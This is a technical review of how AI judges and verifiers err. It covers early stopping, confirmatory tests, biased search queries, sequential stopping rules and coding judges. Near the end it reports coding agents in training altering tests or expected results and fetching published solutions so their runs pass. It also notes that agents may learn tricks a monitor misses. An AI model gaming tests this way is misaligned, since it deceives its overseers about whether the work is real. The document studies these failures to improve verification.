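Most tasks have several requirements. A judge can fail the work after finding one clear violation, but it must check every requirement before passing the work. A judge that stops after a few satisfied requirements and assumes the rest are met will produce false accepts, which fits DeepSeek's errors on the data tasks. In the search tasks, stopping early can instead produce false rejects, because Shi and colleagues instruct the judge to reject any claim it can't verify.

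It is hard to tell how many errors come from stopping early. Shi and colleagues sort failures into missing tool calls, wrong tools, misread results and wrong reasoning from accurate evidence. For DeepSeek without extended thinking, misread results and wrong reasoning make up at least 78% of the errors in every task type, but an early stop can fall under either of those two categories.

In one task, an agent had to fix a neural network layer that accepted 256 input channels instead of 512. The agent changed something else. The judge read the whole file and traced this change in detail, but never checked the faulty layer's input size. Shi and colleagues class this as misread output. It is also a case of stopping before checking the decisive state, although the judge already had the relevant line in its context.

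Another judge had to check whether an agent had found a particular mathematics paper and renamed it `answer.html`. The judge searched for the file, found that it did not exist and wrote that the agent had not created it. It had checked enough to fail the agent, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of its token budget before it gave a final verdict, or that the software extracted an earlier answer.

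More checking would not have fixed every error. One agent was told to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each in its original place. The judge compared all the files, found the remaining copies, and considered a strict reading of the task, under which the work fails. It still passed the work because the agent's reading seemed defensible.

Models that search to answer questions also stop early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites SeekBench, a study in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of trajectories.

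### Continuing too long

One sample run in AJ-Bench shows the opposite error. The task was to move a picture to the right side of slide 2. After two actions, the judge had seen the picture on the right of slide 2, and a third action showed that the picture had started on the left. The judge then took three more actions, which returned facts it already had. It correctly treated the picture as moved, so the extra checks only wasted time.

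The instructions may encourage this. For office tasks, Shi and colleagues require at least two evidence-gathering actions and tell the judge to explore every relevant sheet, tab or slide. They also tell it to trust clear indicators on the screen instead of seeking more confirmation. For the data tasks, they ask the judge to be thorough but don't say when it has enough evidence.

Extra checks can also alter the evidence. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriCUA* that inspecting a live interface changes it. A judge that clicks through a document may close a dialog or change a selection that it later needs to see.

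In one example of a missed stopping point, the task required notes on every slide. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 asked for a comparison of all the slides, and the model operating the interface kept scrolling without reaching a verdict. Finding one slide without notes would have been enough to show that the task had failed. In 33 cases where the recorded screenshots did not show the decisive state, 16.2% of the actions taken under GPT-5.4's direction were aimless scrolling or waiting, and 19.8% returned to something already inspected.

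A judge may also keep searching a source that returns nothing useful. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied this in agents that answer questions or verify facts. They replaced search results with irrelevant paragraphs and asked the agents whether each result was useful. The agents called these results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models answered at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching.

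### When a summary drops the decisive line

A judge can open the right page and still miss the evidence. Web pages are often long, so Shi and colleagues have the judge's own model summarise each page, and the judge reads only the summary. The summary keeps what seems important in general and may leave out a detail the verdict depends on, such as a single date in a table.

Suppose an answer claims that a film opened in China and the United States on 12 January, and a page lists the release date for each country. A summary of the page might be "The film opened in January 2024 and played in many countries." This is accurate but leaves out the two dates, so the judge can't compare them. It may reject a correct answer as unverifiable. If the Chinese release was a week later, the judge may see the American date elsewhere, assume that the Chinese one matches, and accept a false answer.

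The omission also makes it harder for the judge to stop at the right point, because nothing in the summary shows that a line is missing. The judge may stop as if it had read the full page, or keep searching for a fact that was on the first page it opened. Opening the page again may produce another summary without the date. A tool that returned the relevant passages word for word, or let the judge search the full text, would avoid this.

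Shi and colleagues did not compare summaries with full pages, so the size of the effect is unknown. They attribute about 40% of DeepSeek's errors on deep search and 57% on wide search to misread tool results, but this category does not distinguish bad summaries from good summaries that DeepSeek misread.

Converting office files to plain text carries a similar risk. Dücker and colleagues note that the conversion can remove formulas, layout and references between files. A total typed by hand then looks the same as one the spreadsheet calculates. Their judge, Gandalf, has read-only access to the original files. But Archipelago, a judge that works from extracted text, came close to Gandalf on the banking tasks, so the average loss can be small even when some criteria become impossible to check.

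### More turns, more reasoning and more input

Shi and colleagues varied DeepSeek's turn limit on several task types to test whether a larger limit helps. F1 rose as the limit increased, with the largest gains at low limits. The gains were larger for text documents and presentations than for the other types, probably because the judge often has to click through several views to find what it needs. A low limit forces a judge to stop early, so this experiment measures how much stopping too early lowers F1. It provides little evidence about needless checks, since a judge with a high limit can still stop sooner.

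More turns help only while the tools return something new. When Zhang and colleagues told small models how many actions they could take, the models tended to answer as they reached that limit. Doubling the limit when a source was failing roughly doubled the tool calls but didn't improve the answers.

GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. From medium to high, its scores rose on both kinds of search but fell on the other five task types. The largest fall, from 72.0 to 63.6, was on text documents, but that category has only 24 trajectories, so a few changed verdicts can move the score by several points.

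DeepSeek scored 77.3 without extended thinking and 77.1 with it. Shi and colleagues describe the thinking version as worse, but the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that thinking gave no overall gain. This is plausible, since further reasoning can't supply a fact that the judge never collected or that a summary removed. In the duplicate-files case, further reasoning led the judge to abandon the correct rule it had already worked out.

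In the office tasks, Shi and colleagues also varied whether the judge saw screenshots, an accessibility tree, or both. An accessibility tree is a text description of the elements on the screen, including their names and positions. Seeing both worked best for spreadsheets. For presentations, the tree alone did about as well as both. For text documents, screenshots alone worked best, and adding the tree lowered accuracy.

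AJ-Bench suggests that the extra input distracts the judge, but does not test this explanation. The software may also cut the tree off at a length limit, and the tree may show internal names that don't match those in the task.

More evidence can make a judgment less accurate in practice, although in principle it should never hurt. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, prove that adding a judge to a panel could not increase the expected error if one knew exactly how to combine the verdicts. But one has to learn the combination from limited data. On one set of chat comparisons, going from the best single judge to all seven raised the squared error from 0.232 to 0.246, and on a set of summaries it rose from 0.045 to 0.060. Zhu and colleagues therefore stop adding judges when the gain on separate validation data falls below a threshold. A developer could choose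 a tool-using judge's inputs in the same way.

### Rules for stopping

Many of these problems arise because the model stops checking based only on a turn limit and its own sense of when it is done. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes such a judge, with a cap of 50 iterations and no confidence threshold.

Statistics offers a more exact rule. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) credits Abraham Wald with the sequential probability ratio test, from 1945. Applied to a judge, the test compares how likely the results so far would be if the work were flawed and if it were good:

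$$\Lambda_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{P(o_i \mid \text{flawed})}{P(o_i \mid \text{good})}$$

Here $o_i$ is the result of check $i$. The judge fails the work when $\Lambda_t$ rises above an upper threshold, passes it when $\Lambda_t$ falls below a lower one, and otherwise runs another check. Thresholds of about 19 and 1/19 keep both kinds of error near 5%.

Suppose a flawed program fails 30% of tests, while a good one fails 1% because of occasional faults in the test harness. A failed test multiplies the ratio by 30, so one failure at the start is enough to reject the program. A successful test multiplies it by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71, so the judge needs nine successes in a row before it can accept. As before, a fail can need much less evidence than a pass.

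The calculation assumes that the judge knows these probabilities and that the tests are independent. Nine tests that all miss the same fault provide little more evidence than one, but the formula would count each of them in full.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates the ratio from past data instead. As an agent works, a judge or another model scores each action, and the system compares the sequence of scores with those from earlier successful and unsuccessful runs. If the ratio crosses a threshold, the system flags the run as a failure and can end it.

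The threshold has to allow for repeated checking. If a good run had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten steps, its chance of at least one would be about 40%. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore take the highest ratio each successful past run reached and set the threshold from those maxima. With at least 59 successful runs, they can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. On one dataset, stopping failing runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

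This guarantee covers only false rejects, and only for runs similar to the past ones. DeepSeek's main problem on the data tasks was false accepts. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a developer can reverse the test to limit false accepts instead, but no one appears to have tried this on AJ-Bench.

#### Learned and enforced stopping

Wang and colleagues train the judge to decide when to stop checking. VeriCUA lists what must be true for the task to succeed and marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It passes the work if all items are satisfied and fails it if any is violated. Otherwise it sends the unresolved items to a second model, the Probe, which inspects the live interface and reports back. There are at most two such rounds.

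The training reward addresses both stopping errors. Skipping the Probe increases the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. The judge gets the lowest reward if it runs out of rounds without giving a verdict. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average agreement with the known outcomes from 69.6% to 74.1% across desktop, mobile and web tasks, though the gain on web tasks was only 1.25 points.

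Wang and colleagues conclude that strategy matters more than scale. Untrained judges from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4 all scored between 68% and 70%. But size mattered below that range, where untrained judges with 2 billion and 1 billion parameters scored 62.2% and 50.5%. Untrained GPT-5.4 also nearly matched the trained judge on desktop tasks, scoring 81.9% against 82.0%.

Part of VeriCUA's advantage comes from asking for more specific checks. One task required the judge to confirm that a presentation setting was off. The Probe found the setting in two steps when the request named its menu, but took nine steps without finding it when the request named only the setting.

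A developer can also enforce a stopping rule outside the model. *HESP* (2026), a system that investigates security alerts, accepts a conclusion only if it scores at least 0.8 and cites a supporting observation of the current state. Otherwise, the system returns the conclusion to the model as feedback. Requiring such a citation could also stop a judge from passing a file it never opened, although it would not catch a judge that opened the file and missed the fault.

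Zhang and colleagues enforce the opposite limit. After the agent rates five results in a row as useless, the software removes every option except answering. With this limit, every model they tested succeeded more often when a source was failing. Putting the same rule in the prompt worked only partly. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 of 284 questions right when it was forced to answer at that point, but had answered only one of them when it wasn't forced.

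Those agents could fall back on what they remembered. A judge that has to give a pass or fail after five useless results would also have to rely on memory, which the tools were supposed to prevent. Letting it return "unable to verify" and send the case to a person or a different tool would be safer.

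## Choosing tests and search queries that can only confirm

A judge can run many confirmatory checks and learn almost nothing, because these checks nearly always return results that are about equally likely for flawed and good work. In Wald's sequential test, such results barely change the likelihood ratio. Language models often write confirmatory checks, probably because they have usually read the work or the claim before they decide how to test it.

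### An expected value copied from the code

Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of €100 or more, and a program computes the price like this:

`def price(total): return total * 0.9 if total > 100 else total`

The programmer wrote `>` where the rule needs `>=`, so an order of exactly €100 gets no discount. The program handles every other order correctly.

To test the boundary, a judge needs an input and an expected value. It could run the program on 100, see that it returns 100, and write `assert price(100) == 100`, but this test compares the program with itself. If the program had returned 90 or 7, the judge would have copied that number instead, so this kind of test would pass for any program that gives the same output twice. Working out the expected value by reading the code has the same problem, because it also gives 100.

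If the judge instead works out the expected price from the shop's rule, it finds that a €100 order qualifies for the discount and should cost €90. It then writes `assert price(100) == 90`, which fails because the program returns 100. The same test would pass on a correct program, so its result depends on whether the program follows the rule.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, sort tests by running each one on the faulty program and on a corrected version. Their four categories fit the example as follows:

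| Test | Faulty program | Corrected program | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| `price(100) == 90` | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| `price(100) == 100` | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| `price(150) == 135` | passes | passes | weak |
| `price(150) == 130` | fails | fails | invalid |

A judge has no corrected version of the program to compare against, so it sees only one result per test. A test that expects the faulty output and a test too weak to detect the fault will both pass, and both look like evidence that the program works. A failed test may have found a real fault or may contain a wrong expected value, and a judge that assumes the fault is real will sometimes reject good work.

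### How often models write the fault into the test

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis found this tendency in models in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024). They gave four models code from 24 Java projects and asked whether a given assertion, the line that states the expected result, was correct. When they put a fault in the code and left the correct assertion alone, the models began to treat the faulty code as the standard. With the whole class in the prompt, accuracy on correct assertions fell from 55% to 39% for DeepSeek V3, from 60% to 47% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 81% to 72% for Codestral, a model specialised in code.

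Many test generators make the same assumption. *CoverUp* (2024), for example, asks the model to revise tests that fail to run or that reach no new code. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that such tools repair or discard failing tests, whereas a developer would ask whether the code or the test was wrong. Repairing the discount function's test this way would mean changing the correct 90 to 100.

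To measure the consequences, they inserted small faults into 145 past changes to three Python libraries. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model could write a test that caught it. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code, the faulty new code, the difference between them, and six turns to write a test that passed and covered the changed lines.

| Share of tests | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
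|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Between 58% and 82% of the tests passed on code with a known fault (the middle two rows combined). Of the tests that failed, only 11% to 14% had found the fault, and the rest were invalid. These results are partly due to the procedure, which required the model to revise each test until it passed. A judge that did not revise its failing tests would probably do better.

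In one SciPy case, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error. After later changes to the project, 83% to 91% of such tests still passed only on the faulty code, so a judge that relies on a project's existing tests may use tests that enforce faults.

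### Writing the tests before reading the code

An obvious remedy is to write the tests from the task description alone. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tried this with five models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models wrote ten solutions to each problem in three collections of Python tasks. For each task, the researchers kept at most one faulty solution, the one that failed the fewest reference tests, and had the models write tests for it. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty solution and passed on the reference solution.

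Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults. The rate was about 14% when the faulty code appeared earlier in the same conversation, as it does when a coding assistant tests its own program. In a fresh conversation, adding the code to the description lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Tests written from both the code and the description had a detection rate only 1.9 points higher than tests written from the code alone.

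Asking the models to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or check their own tests did not remove the effect. The models' fault detection rate was still 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost 7,800 tests when it checked its own tests and about 4,400 from the description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults. Even with only a deliberately vague description, the models found more faults than with a description and the code.

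The expected values are the likely cause. In many cases, tests written from the description reached fault-exposing inputs less often than the other tests did, yet detected more faults. The other tests had in effect run `price(100)` and expected 100. But poor inputs can matter just as much. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) found in an earlier experiment that about 75% of the defects that valid tests missed went undetected because no test supplied the input that triggers them.

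In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written tests found at most about 30% of faults, even with inputs that trigger the fault and an explicit specification. A judge can write its tests in a separate call that contains only the task, but passing them would still be weak evidence that the work is good. These detection rates also leave out tests that fail on correct code, which would make a judge reject good work.

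### Queries that contain the claim

A search query can have the same defect. Suppose a judge has to check the sentence "Vitamin C prevents colds" and considers three queries:

| Query | Pages it tends to return |
|---|---|
| vitamin C prevents colds | supplement shops, health blogs and news items that repeat the claim |
| vitamin C common cold randomised trials | trial reports and reviews, whatever they found |
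| vitamin C does not prevent colds | fact-checks and articles that dispute the claim |

The query for the opposite of the claim is as one-sided as the query that contains the claim. It is useful mainly alongside the other queries, because it can find objections that they miss.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the wording can matter. Suppose the query that contains the claim returns a supporting page 90% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Each supporting page then multiplies Wald's ratio by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. If the figures for the neutral query are 70% and 20%, each supporting page multiplies the ratio by 0.29. To reach the threshold of 1/19 used earlier, the judge would need about 25 supporting pages from the first query but only three from the neutral one. Pages that repeat a popular claim often copy one another, so even 25 may be too few.

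In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had the Llama 3.1 model in a fact-checking system write a supporting, refuting or neutral document about each claim. The type of document affected which evidence the system retrieved, and about half of the evidence was unique to each perspective. The model also refused to write some supporting documents for claims it judged false, which biased the evidence against those claims.

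The verdicts nevertheless stayed stable. The shared half of the evidence may have been enough to decide most cases, or the model may have relied on its parametric knowledge. When asked directly, without any evidence, it gave a verdict on roughly half of the claims. So the experiment shows that wording changes what a judge reads, but gives little evidence that it often changes the verdict. The effect could be larger for claims that a model's training data didn't cover.

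Designers of fact-checking systems guard against one-sided evidence in several ways. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes an agent that writes several queries per claim, using synonyms and question forms. Because the queries also use keywords from the claim, they may all return mostly pages that support it. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives an agent written instructions drawn from expert practice, which require it to search for counter-evidence and avoid a list of query patterns.

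*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) divides fact-checking between an Advocate, told to find the strongest case that the evidence supports, and a Challenger, told to look for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. The Challenger doesn't see the Advocate's reply, and both may judge the claim true or false, so neither has to invent an opposing case. But both read the same fixed set of passages. A Challenger in this position can notice an objection that the Advocate overlooked, but can't recover a page that the search queries didn't return.

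### Wason's task, for people and for models

Psychologists have studied this habit since an experiment by Peter Wason in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them propose other triples, answering yes if a triple fit the rule and no if it didn't. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 gets a yes and keeps the wrong guess. Proposing 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, but it refutes the guess because those numbers don't rise by two. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) attributes people's difficulty with the task to a "positive test strategy", in which they test cases that fit their hypothesis.

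*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants named the rule at the first attempt and 21 found it eventually. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among the other participants.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha later argued that testing examples you expect to fit the rule is often reasonable. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can refute it. Someone who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "rising by two" will get a no for 1, 5, 9.

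Their point applies to judges too. Running a program and expecting the right answer is a positive test of the hypothesis that the program is correct, and it works well when a fault affects many inputs. If the discount function took off 20% instead of 10%, `price(150) == 135` would fail. The same test misses the boundary fault because that fault affects only one input. So a test is confirmatory if it would probably pass on flawed work too, not merely because the judge expects it to pass.

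Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven models a version of Wason's task, counting Qwen3 models with and without a reasoning mode separately. Each game began with a triple that fitted four plausible rules, one of which was the hidden rule. On each of up to 45 turns, the model stated a guess and proposed a triple. Success ranged from 6% of games for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models that tested against their own guesses more often generally did better. But reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% even though its ratio of triples that tested against its guess to triples that fitted it fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so the choice of tests explains only part of the difference in success.

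They also tried two prompts based on studies of people. One tells the model to take a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other asks for two rules at once, one for the triples that get a yes and one for those that get a no, which gives the model a reason to explore both. The paper reports that average success rose from 42% to 56%, but its detailed results show that this covers only the six models that reasoned before answering. For the other five, success was 19% without either prompt, 25% with the opposites prompt and 13% with the two-rule prompt.

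An instruction to look for counterexamples may therefore help a capable judge and confuse a weaker one. These games also favour tests that try to refute a guess, because their hidden rules tend to be broad. The model makes the guess itself, so the results don't cover bias from someone else's opinion in the prompt.

### POPPER: checking that a test could come out differently

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system, POPPER, that tests broad claims against large datasets. One such claim is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein of the immune system. POPPER starts from the null hypothesis that the claim is false, and tries to refute it:

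1. A model proposes an experiment that should find nothing if the null hypothesis is true. For example, the activity of ZAP70 should then not rise and fall with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues. The model sees the names of the tables and columns but no data, so it can't pick a test because the numbers already look favourable.
2. A relevance checker, also a model, discards the proposal if a true null hypothesis would not imply an empty result.
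3. Another model writes and runs the analysis. It returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no effect.
4. The system converts each p-value $p_i$ into an e-value, $e_i = \kappa p_i^{\kappa - 1}$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the e-values together. It accepts the claim once the product reaches $1/\alpha$.

If the claim is false and the tests are valid, the expected product is at most 1, so the chance of reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, even though the system may stop after any experiment. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the product must reach 10.

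For ZAP70, the first experiment gave a p-value of 1. The published figures match $\kappa = 0.5$, at which a p-value of 1 gives a product of 0.5. The second p-value, 0.0088, multiplied the product by 5.33, to 2.67. The third experiment returned no p-value. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047, which brought the product to 30.78, and POPPER accepted the claim. That total implies that the failed third experiment halved the product, as a p-value of 1 would have done.

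Although Huang and colleagues call these experiments falsifications, each one that succeeds supports the claim. An irrelevant experiment can therefore appear to strongly support a claim it doesn't test. Without the relevance checker, POPPER accepted 34.0% of false claims about interleukin-2, up from 8.2%, and 30.0% of false claims in a similar set about genes, up from 8.5%. On a collection that spans six fields, including biology and economics, the rate rose only from 10.3% to 13.4%. The full system accepted 58% to 64% of the true claims.

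The checker is also a model, and it rated 85% of the proposals as strongly implied, while human raters passed 77%. Most of these tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 claims, so the statistical guarantee doesn't protect against a model that designs or reads its tests badly. In an analysis of failures, misread p-values caused 35.9%, ineffective experiments 28.1%, and tests that did not follow from the claim 17.2%.

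A judge could use the relevance check without the statistics by asking, before each test, whether flawed work would be likely to give a different result. Flawed work probably wouldn't give a different result on `price(100) == 100`.

### Veritas: verifiers that are too lenient, too strict or missing

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers, programs that pass or fail an agent's work. A coding agent writes each verifier from the task and the starting environment before there is any work to judge, so it can't copy expected values from that work. It can still write a check that never fails, guess a wrong expected value, or deliver no working verifier.

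Veritas gives an ordinary coding agent a header listing the evidence that the verifier will receive, a library of 19,603 domain rules that tasks may leave unstated, and nine principles for writing the checks. The principles require a verifier to fail work that does nothing or only claims success, and to pass correct work even if it differs in form from the expected solution.

One task shows how a verifier can be too lenient. An agent had to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from sensor signals, but the environment contained signals only from an undamaged plate. The verifier written without the additions ran the program on those signals and checked only that it returned a point on the plate. A placeholder program that always returned the plate's centre passed this check. Veritas's verifier altered the signals to imitate damage at three known points and required an answer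 within 3 cm of each, a test the placeholder could not pass.

In another task, an agent had to predict certain positions in six protein sequences. The verifier written by Qwen Code, a coding agent, computed its own answer using a rule fitted to the training examples, required an exact match, and rejected the only correct solution. Veritas's verifier accepted that solution because it checked only the format and whether each position held the right kind of amino acid. However, a well-formed answer with the wrong positions would also pass if those positions held that kind of amino acid. The wrong solutions used to test the verifier all had missing or damaged answer files, so they did not expose this gap.

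Using GLM-5.2, Veritas agreed with the official verdicts better than seven other coding agents did on all four benchmarks that run the work. Agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, with missing verdicts counted as errors. Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks, compared with 0.73 for the best competitor, 0.72 compared with 0.69 on software repairs, 0.47 compared with 0.39 on command-line tasks, and 0.55 compared with 0.47 on scientific tasks. These leads are small, since two runs of the same competitor on the customer-service tasks differed by 0.08. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could compare them.

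Most of the remaining errors are false rejects. On the command-line tasks, Veritas's verifiers rejected 97% of the attempts in which the agent did nothing, but passed only 45% of the reference solutions. Few of these failures came from missing verdicts. Without the writing principles, Veritas's score on customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25, because the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work.

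Official verifiers tend to make the opposite error, accepting work they should reject. Of the 146 customer-service tasks that Zhang and colleagues audited, 23 gave full marks to an agent that did nothing, and another 33 accepted at least one attempt with a skipped step or a slightly wrong value. Some of Veritas's apparent false rejects could therefore be correct, although the researchers removed the official errors they had found before they scored it.

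## Reading program output and error traces: the Qwen coding judges

Even when a test is good, the judge still has to work out what caused its output. A run may fail because the evaluated program is wrong, but also because the judge's own test contains a mistake, the test harness crashed, the machine lacks a package, or the run reached a time limit. Some tests also fail by chance because they depend on timing or random numbers.

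Suppose an agent had to write a function, `monthly_total`, that adds up a shop's sales for a month. The task allows pandas, a Python library for working with tables, and the agent lists it in `requirements.txt`, the file that names the packages to install. The function is correct. The judge copies the files to a fresh machine, writes a test and gets this trace:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
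  File "/judge/test_sales.py", line 1, in <module>
    from shop.sales import monthly_total
  File "/work/shop/sales.py", line 2, in <module>
    import pandas as pd
ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'pandas'
exit code: 1
```

Python lists the calls that led to an error with the most recent last, so people usually start looking for the fault at the bottom. Here the bottom entry is in the agent's file, `sales.py`. A judge that looks no further will write that the program crashes on import and give it a failing grade. But the crash happens because the judge never installed the packages in `requirements.txt`, and the test passes once they are installed.

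A faulty program can also produce the same kind of message. The agent would be to blame if the task had allowed only Python's standard library, or if the agent had misspelt the import as `panda`. The trace shows where Python stopped, but the judge needs the task and the set-up to decide whether the agent was at fault.

Other causes need other checks:

| Possible cause | What the judge might see | A check that helps |
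|---|---|---|
| Evaluated program | A wrong value for a valid input | Work out the right value again from the task |
| Judge's own test | An error because the test passes text where the task specifies a number | Compare the call with the task |
| Test harness | Every test fails in the same way | Run a trivial test that must pass |
| Missing package | `ModuleNotFoundError` | Install the listed packages and run again |
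| Time limit | The run stops without a failed test | Time a known-good program on the same machine |
| Chance | The test fails on some runs and passes on others | Repeat the run several times |

A judge that can't recognise environment failures gets much less evidence from a failed run. In the earlier example of Wald's test, flawed programs failed 30% of tests and good ones 1%, so one failure multiplied the likelihood ratio by 30. If one run in five fails because of the environment, whatever the program does, flawed programs fail 44% of runs and good ones about 21%, so a failure multiplies the ratio by only 2.1.

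### An exit code of 0 after a failure

A program returns a number called an exit code when it ends, and by convention 0 means success. A judge can misread this too. Suppose a script that checks a shop's orders ends like this:

```
try:
    check_all_orders()
except Exception as error:
    print("warning:", error)
print("done")
```

If the check crashes on the first of 500 orders, the script catches the error, prints a warning, prints "done" and exits with code 0 without checking the other 499. A judge that reads only the last line or the exit code will count this as a pass.

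A run can also succeed because it contained no tests. Before version 3.12, Python's built-in test runner printed "Ran 0 tests" and "OK" when it found no tests, and returned exit code 0. Pytest, another common runner, returns 5. But a judge may shorten long output with a command such as `pytest | tail -5`, and the shell then normally reports the exit code of `tail`, which is 0. The judge should check how many tests ran and whether they include the ones it meant to run.

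### A judge that checks whether the tests fit the task

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes several judges it built to train coding agents. One of them grades training tasks instead of solutions. Each task comes from a pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project on GitHub, and includes a written description, a copy of the project from before the change, and a script that runs tests. If the tests demand something the description doesn't ask for, training will penalise correct programs.

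The judge works inside a copy of the project, where it can open files, run commands and read the tests. It takes 24 to 37 turns on average. It then decides whether the description is clear enough for an engineer to attempt a fix, and whether the tests match the description or are stricter or more lenient than it. The team runs the judge three or five times and takes a majority vote.

The table compares its verdicts with labels from people. The reference patch is the change that the project actually adopted.

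| Judge | Clear description: F1 | Matching tests: precision | Matching tests: recall | Matching tests: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, 3 votes | 94.7 | 74.0 | 78.7 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes | 93.8 | 73.5 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-Max, 5 votes | 93.2 | 72.7 | 85.1 | 78.4 |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes, with examples | 92.3 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes, with examples and reference patch | 90.8 | 75.9 | 87.2 | 81.2 |

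The rows differ by only a few tasks. The percentages fit a set in which 47 tasks have matching tests. On that count, going from three votes to five raised the number of matching tasks Qwen-Max recognised from 36 to 40, but also raised its wrong accepts from 13 to 15. Adding examples to the three-vote judge cut wrong accepts from 13 to 10. Adding the reference patch as well raised the number of matching tasks it recognised from 37 to 41, but wrong accepts went back up to 13. The patch seems to have made the judge more willing to accept tests in general, not better at spotting bad ones.

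The examples and the patch had the opposite effect on judgments of clarity. The judge no longer accepted any unclear descriptions, but its recall on clear ones fell from 92.2% to 83.1%.

Part of the gap between the two questions may come from the mix of tasks. The recall figures are consistent with 77 of the task descriptions being clear. If the set had 100 tasks, a judge that accepted everything would score 87 on clarity and 64 on matching tests.

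Still, judging whether the tests match the description is inherently harder than judging whether the description is clear. A judge can often assess clarity just by reading the description. To assess the tests, it has to work out what a correct solution would do and compare that with the behaviour the test code covers. Running the tests does not answer the question, because a test that checks the wrong thing can still run without errors.

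The Qwen Team gives several examples of tests that don't match the task description. One description reads "do-while loop", but the tests also require support for bitwise operators. Another says that importing a physics package fails if an optional library is missing, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations. A third asks for code to delete a dataset, and its test expects an exact output message that contains a spelling mistake. A program that deletes the dataset but spells the message correctly fails the test. The error trace would show that the program's output differs from the expected text, and a judge that relied on the test would mark the program as wrong.

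An agent can fail repeatedly at a task because the task is bad. The team found a much larger share of bad tasks among those an agent never solved than among those it often solved. Removing bad tasks from training improved the agent's results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

#### Passing for the wrong reason

A passing run can also mislead a judge about the program. The Qwen Team reviewed the commands that its Qwen-Turbo agent used on training tasks. In 8.3% of runs, the agent changed the test setup, and in 3.7% it changed the tests or their expected results. In 4.3% it fetched a published solution, and 72% of those runs passed, compared with 60% of all runs.

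The test result doesn't show whether the agent copied a fix or worked it out. During training, the team therefore used a monitor to check the log of commands and penalised the runs it flagged. The share of runs that passed the tests but were flagged, averaged over three benchmarks, was 28.6% without this training and 0.6% with it. However, the team used the same monitor to penalise runs and to measure the result, so the agent may have learned tricks that the monitor misses. The team tries to limit this by having another agent look for new tricks and adding them to the monitor.

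### Judging a web page by using it

The Qwen Team first judged web pages from their source code and screenshots. Such a judge can't test whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad email address. Agents trained with its scores also learned to write longer and longer code, because length raised the score.

The judge ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is an identical order. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties may explain part of the low agreement, but ranking models well is still weak evidence that a judge reads each page correctly.

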